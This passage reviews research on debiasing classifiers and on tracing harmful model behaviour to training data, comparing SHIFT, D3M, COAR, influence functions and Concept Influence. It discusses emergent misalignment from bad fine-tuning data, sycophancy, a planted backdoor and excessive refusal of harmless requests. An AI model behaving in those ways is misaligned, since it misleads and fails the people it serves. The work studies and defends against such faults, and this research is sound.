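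The concept bottleneck is a simpler alternative that does not require an SAE or a circuit. It trains the classifier on a short list of scores, each measuring how closely the activations match a concept.

### Is the circuit necessary?

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which fits a regression from the SAE features $z$ at a single layer to the profession $y$:

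$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \mathcal{L}(y, A^\top z) + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The first term measures prediction errors, and the second penalizes large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. A person then reviews the features with the largest coefficients and picks out those related to gender. The rest of the procedure is the same as in SHIFT. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
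|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Sparse probing | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Oracle | 91.7% | 90.5% |

(They also report results for Pythia-70M, but their SHIFT scores there are identical to the original ones, so the Gemma models provide the new evidence.)

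Ablation alone worked less well on the Gemma models than on Pythia because it also damaged their ability to recognize professions. Retraining the linear classifier repaired this damage without bringing the bias back. CircuitLasso used features from only one layer and did as well as SHIFT, which suggests that debiasing requires knowing which features are relevant but not how they connect. On the largest model, the concept bottleneck and sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier on a small number of SAE features, did about as well as either method.

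*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that the task is too easy to be a meaningful test. Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated come from just after the embedding layer, where the model has only turned each token into a vector. Ablating just these ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 76.0% from ablating all 55, while ablating only the other 45 gave 58.5%.

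The post also describes a repair that requires no SAE, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a classifier on the biased set. Using activations from the first layer of Pythia-70M, this classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Word deletion did less well at the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues had used, with an overall accuracy of 86.5% compared with 93.7% at the first layer. Still, an engineer would probably try word deletion first, and on this dataset SHIFT has no clear advantage over it. SHIFT might have an advantage if the spurious signal were harder to find in the text, such as a patronizing tone.

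SHIFT also works only if the SAE has features for the unwanted signal. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested this by cutting each of Pythia-70M's SAEs to an eighth of its size. Worst-group accuracy with SHIFT fell from 76.0% to 48.6%, and retraining raised it to only 57.1%. They then trained the reduced SAEs further on text similar to five of the biographies, which raised accuracy to 78.8%, or 88.5% with retraining.

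The same further training improved the full-size SAEs' result from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining the classifier, but by only half a point with retraining. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels to choose features, so their experiment tests the SAEs but not human judgment. Their 76.0% matches the figure Marks and colleagues obtained with features chosen by a person. If Muhamed and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gain may come from the different way of choosing features.

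Other researchers have automated the choice. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person with an LLM judge, or with a probe trained to predict the spurious signal. *SAEBench* (2025) uses automated SHIFT to compare SAEs on Bias in Bios and a set of Amazon reviews. Both use the score

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

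where each $A$ is an accuracy on the intended task. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining. The probe removes the need for human judgment, but training it requires examples in which gender and profession vary separately. SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody has such examples.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) found that ablating SAE features in Gemma-2-9B can often reduce a stereotype while leaving the model able to recognize the group it concerns. Ablating features chosen by their effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still tell which demographic group a name suggested. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

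### D3M: removing the examples that hurt the worst group

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) repair the training data instead. One of their tasks, CelebA-Age, is to classify photographs of celebrities as young or old. The training set has about 40,000 pictures of young women and old men, and only 10,000 of young men and old women. After ordinary training, the classifier's worst-group accuracy is 56.7%.

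D3M first uses TRAK to estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the classifier on each image in a validation set. Averaging these estimates within a group $g$ gives $\tau(g)_i$, the effect of example $i$ on that group. The example's overall score is a weighted average over groups:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

where $\ell_g$ is the classifier's loss on group $g$, so groups that it serves badly count for more. Suppose there are two groups, old women with a loss of 1.2 and old men with a loss of 0.2. Their weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. A picture that hurts old women by 0.4 and helps old men by 0.5 scores 0.73 × (−0.4) + 0.27 × 0.5 = −0.16. D3M removes every example with a negative score and trains a new classifier on the rest.

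AUTO-D3M is a version of D3M for datasets without group labels. It groups together validation examples whose predictions depend on unusual sets of training examples. To find them, it computes the main direction in which the attribution scores vary within each class (their first principal component) and splits the examples along it.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks. In CelebA-Blond, the classifier must recognize blond hair, and 94% of the blond people in the data are women. In Waterbirds, it must tell land birds from water birds, and most of the birds appear against the matching background. In MultiNLI, it must decide how two sentences are related, and words such as "not" are more common when the sentences contradict each other. The table lists worst-group accuracy and the parts of the data that need group labels.

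| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Balanced sampling | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
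| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

The share of worst-group errors that D3M fixes ranges from 27% on MultiNLI to 82% on CelebA-Blond. Average accuracy across groups also rose on all four tasks, so D3M did not improve the worst group by sacrificing the others.

The last three methods in the table require neither kind of explanation. Last-layer retraining keeps the network's features and fits only a new linear classifier to a balanced part of the validation data. Balanced sampling shows the network equal numbers of examples from each group during training. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) trains the network to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

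These simpler methods are competitive with D3M. Balanced sampling matched it on CelebA-Age, and GroupDRO was slightly better on CelebA-Blond and MultiNLI, although both need group labels for the training set. Last-layer retraining, like D3M, needs group labels only for the validation set. It was 1 to 5 percentage points worse than D3M on three tasks and about 2 points better on Waterbirds. Waterbirds has 133 worst-group examples in its validation set and only 56 in its training set, which favors a method that trains on the validation set.

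D3M's clearest advantage over balancing the groups by deletion is that it removes fewer pictures. On CelebA-Age, balancing means discarding 30,000 pictures, while D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. D3M also improved worst-group accuracy more than removing the same number of random pictures did, so the attribution scores contributed to the improvement.

Jain and colleagues used the dataset's other annotations to find five categories of pictures with especially low scores, such as "young" people with gray hair. Many pictures in the lowest-scoring categories had labeling errors, such as confusing platinum blond hair with gray. Removing all five categories and retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, which is about 60% of D3M's improvement, using category descriptions that a person can read and check.

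AUTO-D3M's results are impressive for a method that uses no group labels, but it still required some human judgment. For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues looked through several principal components and chose the one that separated sentences with and without negation. They also applied AUTO-D3M to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which had no labeled biases. For the red wolf class, it found a bias involving coat color. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.3%, or to 52.4% when a person described the bias and assigned the groups by hand. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points in either case. The test set has only 50 images per class, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

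### COAR: removing components on similar image tasks

SHIFT and D3M can't be compared directly, because they fix different classifiers. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces the nearest mechanistic match to D3M, COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR works like a datamodel, with parts of the network in place of training examples. It repeatedly ablates a random 5% of the network's filters (small pattern detectors in an image model) and fits a linear function that predicts the classifier's output based on which filters remain.

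To repair a classifier, COAR compares each filter's estimated contribution on a target set $T$, drawn from the group with poor accuracy, with its contribution on a reference set $R$:

$$t_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of filter $i$'s contribution. A strongly negative $t_i$ means the filter is much worse for the target group than for the reference set, so COAR ablates the filters with the lowest $t_i$.

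On Waterbirds, ablating 210 of the network's 22,720 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 83% with no loss of overall accuracy. On CelebA, ablating 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85%, but overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Shah and colleagues chose the filters using only 20 labeled examples from each group and did not retrain the network.

D3M reached higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets: 87.2% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA-Blond, which is probably the same task as COAR's CelebA. The starting points differ, however. Shah and colleagues used a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18), and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was already 6 points higher. The fix rates allow for this to some extent:

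| Dataset | COAR | D3M |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% | 70% |
| CelebA | 72% | 82% |

Removing examples therefore seems to have worked somewhat better, but the difference could come from the networks or from D3M's larger set of group labels. Finding out would require testing both methods on the same trained classifier. COAR's results are good for a method that only switches filters off.

They are also better than the fact-editing experiments would suggest, since causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. One likely reason is that COAR estimates the effect of ablating many filters together, which is also how it repairs the model. In an ImageNet network, its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the real effects of ablating 5% of the filters, compared with 0.34 for predictions from ablating one filter at a time. COAR does not reveal what any of the filters detect, though, so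 its success is evidence for localization but not for a mechanistic explanation of the bias.

### Biased examples in a language model's training data

Example removal has also had some success with larger language models. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 examples from Bias in Bios, to which they had added 150 gender-biased ones. They measured bias as the share of male physicians each model classified as physicians, minus the share of female physicians it classified as physicians.

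Pan and colleagues' method, DABUF, starts with 50 biased answers from the model. It ranks each training example by how similar its gradient is to the gradient of those answers. Pan and colleagues removed the 100 highest-ranked examples and retrained the models. They did the same with a ranking based on Ada3, a general-purpose tool that compares the meanings of texts.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B gender gap | Gemma-2-9B gender gap |
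|---|---|---|
| No biased examples added | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Biased examples added | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100 examples removed with Ada3 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 100 examples removed with DABUF | 0.14 | 0.02 |

DABUF has a fix rate of 75% on Gemma but only 13% on Llama. The number of biased examples it found doesn't explain the difference, since it removed 67 of the 150 for Gemma and 61 for Llama. Ada3's result on Llama is even stranger, because removing 50 biased examples along with 50 others made the bias much worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that Ada3 removed examples the model needed to learn the task. But the gap could also vary this much between training runs, and then DABUF's small improvement on Llama would mean little. Pan and colleagues did not include a random-removal baseline, which would have helped to settle this.

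### When the bias is perfectly correlated with the label

D3M and DABUF both depend on training data that contain some counterexamples. The training data in the SHIFT experiment had none, since every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Removing examples can't fix that, because no subset of the data contains a counterexample either.

A small linear classifier shows why. Let $p$ be +1 for evidence that someone is a professor and −1 for evidence that they are a nurse, and let $g$ be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The classifier answers "professor" when its score is positive:

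$$s = w_p\, p + w_g\, g$$

In the training data $p$ always equals $g$, so $s = (w_p + w_g)\,p$. Training can therefore determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. A classifier with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives the same scores on this data as one with weights of 1 and 0, but the two differ on a female professor. The first gives her a score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and predicts nurse, while the second gives her a score of 1 and predicts professor. Deleting training examples leaves $p$ equal to $g$ in all the others, so both classifiers still fit the remaining data equally well.

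Ablating the gender feature sets $g$ to zero. The first classifier then gives the female professor a score of 0.3, which is correct. If we retrain it with $g$ still at zero, it can improve only by relying more on $p$. This is why Marks and colleagues could retrain on the same biased biographies without bringing the bias back.

Real biographies vary in how often they mention gender, so deleting those with the most gendered words might weaken the bias a little. But almost every biography in English contains "he" or "she", and deleting examples can't add biographies of female professors.

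Other changes to the data can break a perfect correlation. Deleting the gendered words from each biography did so, and adding biographies of female professors and male nurses would too. The limitation applies only to methods that choose which whole examples to keep, and attribution scores are usually used to make that choice.

Deleting examples can also work when the spurious signal appears in only part of a class. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added a blue square to half of the airplane pictures in a training set, which taught the classifier to call anything with a blue square an airplane. Ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 37% to 84%. Although the square again predicted the label perfectly, deleting the marked pictures should also have solved the problem, because the other half of the airplanes would have remained.

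Developers could easily find counterexamples for professors and nurses, but Marks and colleagues give two harder cases. The examples of each class may come from different sources, so that anything distinctive about a source predicts the label. Or people may be training a model on tasks too difficult for them to judge, so that they give the same ratings to good answers and to answers that merely look good to them. In this second case, people can't label the counterexamples because they can't tell which ones they are.

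The second case matters most for AI safety, and SHIFT's results on biographies are weak evidence about it, because a person can easily see that a feature for the word "she" is irrelevant to someone's profession. Telling a feature for correct answers from one for convincing answers would be much harder. The Alignment Forum post proposes testing whether SHIFT can remove a preference for flattery from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

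### Labels, judgment and computing

The methods differ in who has to do the work. The table omits the labels, such as profession or age, that every classifier needs for ordinary training.

| Method | Extra labels | Human judgment | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | None | Decide which features are irrelevant | SAEs, then a few minutes per classifier |
| Deleting words | None | Name the bias and list the words | One new training run |
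| COAR | Group labels for 20 examples per group | Define the groups | Many runs of the network with random filters off |
| D3M | Group labels for a validation set | Define the groups | TRAK scores from 100 models, then one new training run |
| AUTO-D3M | None | Sometimes choose a principal component | Same as D3M |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a validation set | Define the groups | A new linear classifier |
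| GroupDRO | Group labels for training and validation sets | Define the groups | One new training run |

Training SAEs takes a lot of computation, but it is needed only once per language model, and researchers have published SAEs for several open models. Once the SAEs exist, SHIFT takes little computation. Yin and colleagues found the features for Gemma-2-9B in about 15 minutes with SHIFT and less than 2 with CircuitLasso, not counting the time a person spent interpreting them. D3M trains 100 models, each on half of the data, which takes about as much computation as 50 ordinary training runs. This is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model, which is one reason that DABUF relies on a simple comparison of gradients.

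When a developer can label even a modest balanced set, last-layer retraining is hard to improve on. The oracle in the SHIFT experiments uses essentially this method, fitting a linear classifier to balanced data on top of an unchanged language model. SHIFT with retraining came within about 3 percentage points of the oracle's worst-group accuracy on Pythia-70M and roughly equaled it on the Gemma models. How useful SHIFT is in practice therefore depends on how hard it is to find counterexamples and whether a person can recognize the unwanted signal among the features.

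## Retraining without the examples a method selects

Pan and colleagues could not tell how much of DABUF's effect on gender bias was luck, because they had no random-removal baseline. A more controlled test plants a fault on purpose:

1. Mix known bad examples with a similar number of harmless ones.
2. Fine-tune a model on the mixture and measure how often it misbehaves.
3. Rank all the examples with an attribution method, without telling it which are bad.
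4. Delete the top of the ranking, train the original model again on the rest, and repeat the measurement.

Besides the random-removal baseline, researchers can delete exactly the bad examples, which shows the best possible result.

The planted fault is often emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained on biased political opinions advised a user seeking revenge to use a black-market weapon. Matching words between such an answer and the training examples is not enough to find its source, because the examples may have nothing to do with revenge.

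In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed half of the mixture in several ways, and GPT-4o judged 800 answers from each retrained model.

| Examples removed | Bad examples among them | Misaligned answers | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% | – |
| 6,000 random examples | 3,019 | 13.9% | 26% |
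| Top 6,000 by influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% | 35% |
| Top 6,000 by activation change | 4,058 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Top 6,000 by probe | 4,583 | 2.7% | 86% |
| Top 6,000 by LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% | 100% |
| All the bad examples | 6,000 | 0% | 100% |

The activation method compares how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on a training example with how it changed them on questions that bring out the behavior. The probe separates good answers from bad ones that another model was asked to write. The LLM judge reads each example.

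The judge did best, probably because risky financial advice is easy to recognize. The influence function was barely better than random removal, and a gap that small could be sampling error. The influence function removed 191 more bad examples than the activation method, yet the model retrained without the examples it selected gave twice as many misaligned answers. Some bad examples may therefore matter much more than others, although the difference could also come from chance variation in retraining.

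### Concept Influence: an internal direction as the query

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Concept Influence* that ordinary influence functions are weak because they start from a particular test answer and so can pick up its incidental topics. The answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by SAE features, influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food.

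Their alternative replaces the loss on the test answer with the strength of a trait inside the model. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer for a test input $x$, and let $v$ be a direction that stands for a trait such as "evil". The strength of the trait is $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, and the influence of a training example $z$ on it is

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

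With this sign, a positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the trait. The rest of the formula, including the inverse Hessian, is the same as for ordinary influence functions. For the answer about revenge, the top-scoring groups were now about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula until it needs no gradients:

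1. Treat the Hessian as the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes $-v^\top M \nabla_a L(z)$. The matrix $M$ describes how a weight update that changes the activations on the training example also changes them on the test input.
2. Treat $M$ as the identity matrix too. This leaves $-v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, which no longer depends on the test input.
3. Replace $-\nabla_a L(z)$, the change in activations that would make the training answer more likely, with the difference between the activations for that answer, $y$, and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt, $y'$. This gives projection difference:

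$$v^\top [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$$

4. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives a plain dot product, $v^\top a(x, y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter.

Two training answers might each have a dot product of 0.9 with the "evil" direction. If the model's own answer to the first prompt scores 0.1, the projection difference is 0.8, so the example could teach the model something new. If the second prompt asks for a villain's speech and the model's own answer already scores 0.85, the difference is only 0.05.

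Kowal and colleagues describe these as first-order approximations, but the derivation does not bound the error. Treating $M$ as the identity is an especially strong assumption. It implies that a change learned from one prompt carries over fully to any other, which is least plausible when the training data and test questions are very different.

The simplifications do save a lot of time. Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples:

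| Method | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Dot product | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |

At these rates, scoring a million examples would take about 16 hours with the dot product and nearly two weeks with Concept Influence. The times for the two gradient methods leave out the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Projection difference is slower than the dot product because the model has to write its own answer to every prompt.

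### Four half-bad datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets. In each, half of the answers were good and half were bad:

- **Opinions:** the bad answers express prejudice and invent statistics.
- **Medical advice:** the bad answers are dangerous, such as telling a diabetic to skip insulin.
- **Code:** the bad answers contain security holes.
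- **Mathematics:** the bad answers get school problems wrong, for example by doubling a number that the problem says to halve.

They fine-tuned the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. An LLM judge then scored the models' answers for "evil" and for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

For "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Both projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad answers resemble the behavior the judge scored. On mathematics, the dot product sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. Wrong sums don't look evil, so their activations may hardly point in the "evil" direction, even if training on many of them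 moves the model that way.

The ranking of the methods depended on the trait and the model. Projection difference worked best for sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice. Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, so subtracting its own answer may have helped isolate what the training data added. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction.

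The code dataset was a poor test of removing examples because training on it produced no misalignment in Llama and an "evil" score of only about 1 out of 100 in Qwen. But training Qwen on only the highest-ranked examples raised the score about tenfold, so the ranking contained useful information.

Kowal and colleagues chose their test inputs from the model's worst answers to the evaluation questions, so those questions were not really held out. This may matter little. In a similar experiment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) computed the scores from half of their questions and got the same pattern of results on the full set.

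Using a direction for a trait also requires knowing which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement in a 33-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor. They compared the model's features before and after the backdoor training and kept the new ones, without using information about the trigger. Those features separated backdoor examples from clean ones with an average precision of up to 0.946 when half of the examples were backdoored. The experiment tested how well the features ranked examples, but not whether retraining without the top-ranked examples would remove the backdoor.

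### Keeping 5% of a real dataset

For a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues used the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. For each method, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a model with no previous training as an assistant, on only the examples that the method rated safest.

| Training data | Harm score | Capability score |
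|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| Full dataset | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by dot product | 0.8 | 67 |

The dot product, the crudest of the four methods, gave the best result, cutting the harm score by 65% while keeping the full gain in capability. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when more than 10% of the data was kept. When very little was kept, it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error.

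Some of the reduction in harm may come from training on less data, since the harm score generally rose with the amount of data. The scores are also very low on a scale of 0 to 100. The result is still useful because a developer can compute the dot product before any fine-tuning and discard most of the dataset. The developer could instead use the same direction to steer the model during training and keep all the data.

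### When all the examples are bad

Paulo and colleagues removed the harmless half of the mixture and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They trained 12 models for each condition, varying the LoRA's starting weights and the order of the data, so their results are less likely to be due to chance than those of most retraining tests.

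Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, a fix rate of 11%. Removing a random 20% hardly changed the misalignment rate, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore ranked the examples meaningfully, but removing the highest-scoring ones did little to fix the model.

A small part of the dataset was enough to cause the full misalignment. Training on a random 5%, or about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. The misalignment rate reached 60% with the most influential 5%. It was still about 20% with the least influential 5%, so low-scoring examples were also harmful.

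Harmless data seems to make deletion more effective. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, the probe left 1,417 bad examples in the training set, but these made up less than a quarter of it, and only 2.7% of the answers were misaligned. The LLM judge left 163, and no answers were misaligned. The two experiments used different kinds of advice, but a developer with plenty of good data probably doesn't have to find every bad example.

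Paulo and colleagues also ranked the bad examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. Training on examples it rated more harmful generally led to more misalignment, though the differences were mostly smaller than with influence scores. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful had no significant effect. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good advice into the dataset, WildGuard distinguished good from bad almost perfectly and EK-FAC was less accurate, but filtering with EK-FAC reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. EK-FAC did poorly in Rosser and Lee's experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Paulo and colleagues' query contrasted aligned and misaligned answers to the same question, which would cancel out features that all the answers share.

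They also had an LLM judge rate each example for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential for harm. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. An LLM judge may be the best tool for finding openly bad examples in a mixture, but less useful for deciding which of them affect misalignment most.

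The scores also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models of various sizes, and in each case removing the most influential examples gave a lower misalignment rate than removing the least influential. But scores from one model usually worked less well for filtering another model's data, so a developer can't rely on a cheaper model to score the data for a more expensive one. For career and educational advice, the correlation between two models' scores was sometimes negative, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model.

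### Tracing an attention head to its training data

The query can also be a component. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which pretraining samples build an induction head, an attention head that predicts whatever followed the current token last time. They restricted the influence formula to the head's own weights, $\theta_h$:

$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top H_h^{-1} \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

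Here $H_h$ is the part of the Hessian for those weights, approximated with EK-FAC, and $f$ measures how well the head performs its function on a set of test sequences.

Chen and colleagues applied this to four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the part of pretraining when induction heads appear. They then repeated that part, removing or duplicating at most 10% of the samples. Removing high-influence samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing either to random samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for the heads that record the previous token.

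Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate text with similar patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%, even though the patterns came from the smallest model's data.

Deletion was much less successful at removing a component. Models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar induction scores. The heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the samples for part of training. Predicting repeated text is useful almost everywhere in a corpus, so a model can still learn it from the remaining samples. The same would probably apply to a harmful component that also helped predict ordinary data.

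The models became better at using earlier text to predict later text when induction heads formed sooner, and worse when the heads formed later. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support this ability, but they acknowledge possible hidden confounders. Repetitive text might also teach the ability in other ways.

### Attribution to a symbolic policy

For a behavior such as refusal, nobody may know which component to trace. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead fit a simple equation that predicts refusal from 75 SAE features in Llama-3.2-3B:

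$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ holds the feature activations for one prompt, and $Y$ holds the log probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". The weights $W$ are the "symbolic policy". Habibi and colleagues estimated how one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change $W$ through its effect on either the activations or the probability of refusal.

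This can expose a training example's side effects. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. It also strengthened the link between questions about religious and ethnic groups and refusal, and made the feature for copyright questions count more toward compliance.

Habibi and colleagues flagged examples whose main effect was on the wrong features, removed them and fine-tuned the model again. In one version they used an automatic threshold, and in the other a person reviewed the flagged examples. The table shows how an LLM judge classified the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The number of harmless prompts refused in each case is calculated from the published precision and recall.

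| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Automatic removal | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Human review reduced wrongful refusals by about a quarter with almost no loss of safety. But the model before fine-tuning was still slightly more accurate, and the 4.5-point gain over using all the examples amounts to nine answers. Habibi and colleagues ran each condition once and did not test removing examples at random. They acknowledge that the smaller dataset or its different balance of examples could explain part of the gain.

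The equation also describes the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. If the method helped, it probably did so by directing a person's attention to questionable examples.

### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

Nearly all these experiments delete or duplicate examples, but a developer can also change an example's content. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these options on the same examples in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

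Luo and colleagues ranked the fine-tuning data with EK-FAC and selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. For each set, they trained models with the examples deleted, with their weight doubled, and with their answers rewritten. They rewrote the answers either to decline the question or to encourage the model to answer anyway. They made the same changes to random examples and kept the order of the training data fixed.

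Deleting and upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting examples had much larger effects in the intended direction, and rewriting influential examples had more effect than rewriting random ones. The influence formula is supposed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight, so it's surprising that the scores were more useful for rewriting, which the formula doesn't cover.

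Many of the selected examples concerned questions that were hard or impossible to answer. In one, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar, and the response compared them confidently when it should probably have expressed doubt. Deleting that example removes a small push toward overconfidence, while rewriting it also teaches the model how to respond to such questions. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the influence scores with the new answers, the examples that had counted against abstention now counted in favor of it.

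They also tried using a direction for unanswerable questions to select examples. This worked about as well as influence scores when the rewritten answers discouraged abstention, but much worse when the answers encouraged it, probably because many of the examples furthest along the direction already declined to answer, so rewriting them changed little. To strengthen a behavior, a developer has to find examples where it is appropriate but missing, and a direction alone may not distinguish these from examples where it is already present.

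Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. In the table, WildJailbreak and HarmBench use harmful prompts, while XSTest checks for excessive refusal. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change | Examples changed | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete | Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
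| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight | Predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite to comply | Predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
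| Rewrite to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

On WildJailbreak, rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal removed 42% of the failures, while rewriting random examples removed about 1%. The HarmBench score improved by only 11%. Neither deleting nor upweighting the selected examples improved either score.

After the repair, the model's XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model refusing harmless requests. But the score fell just as far when they rewrote the same examples to encourage compliance, so excessive refusal may not be the whole explanation. For abstention, they found no clear sign of such damage, and the model improved mostly on the kinds of question they had targeted.

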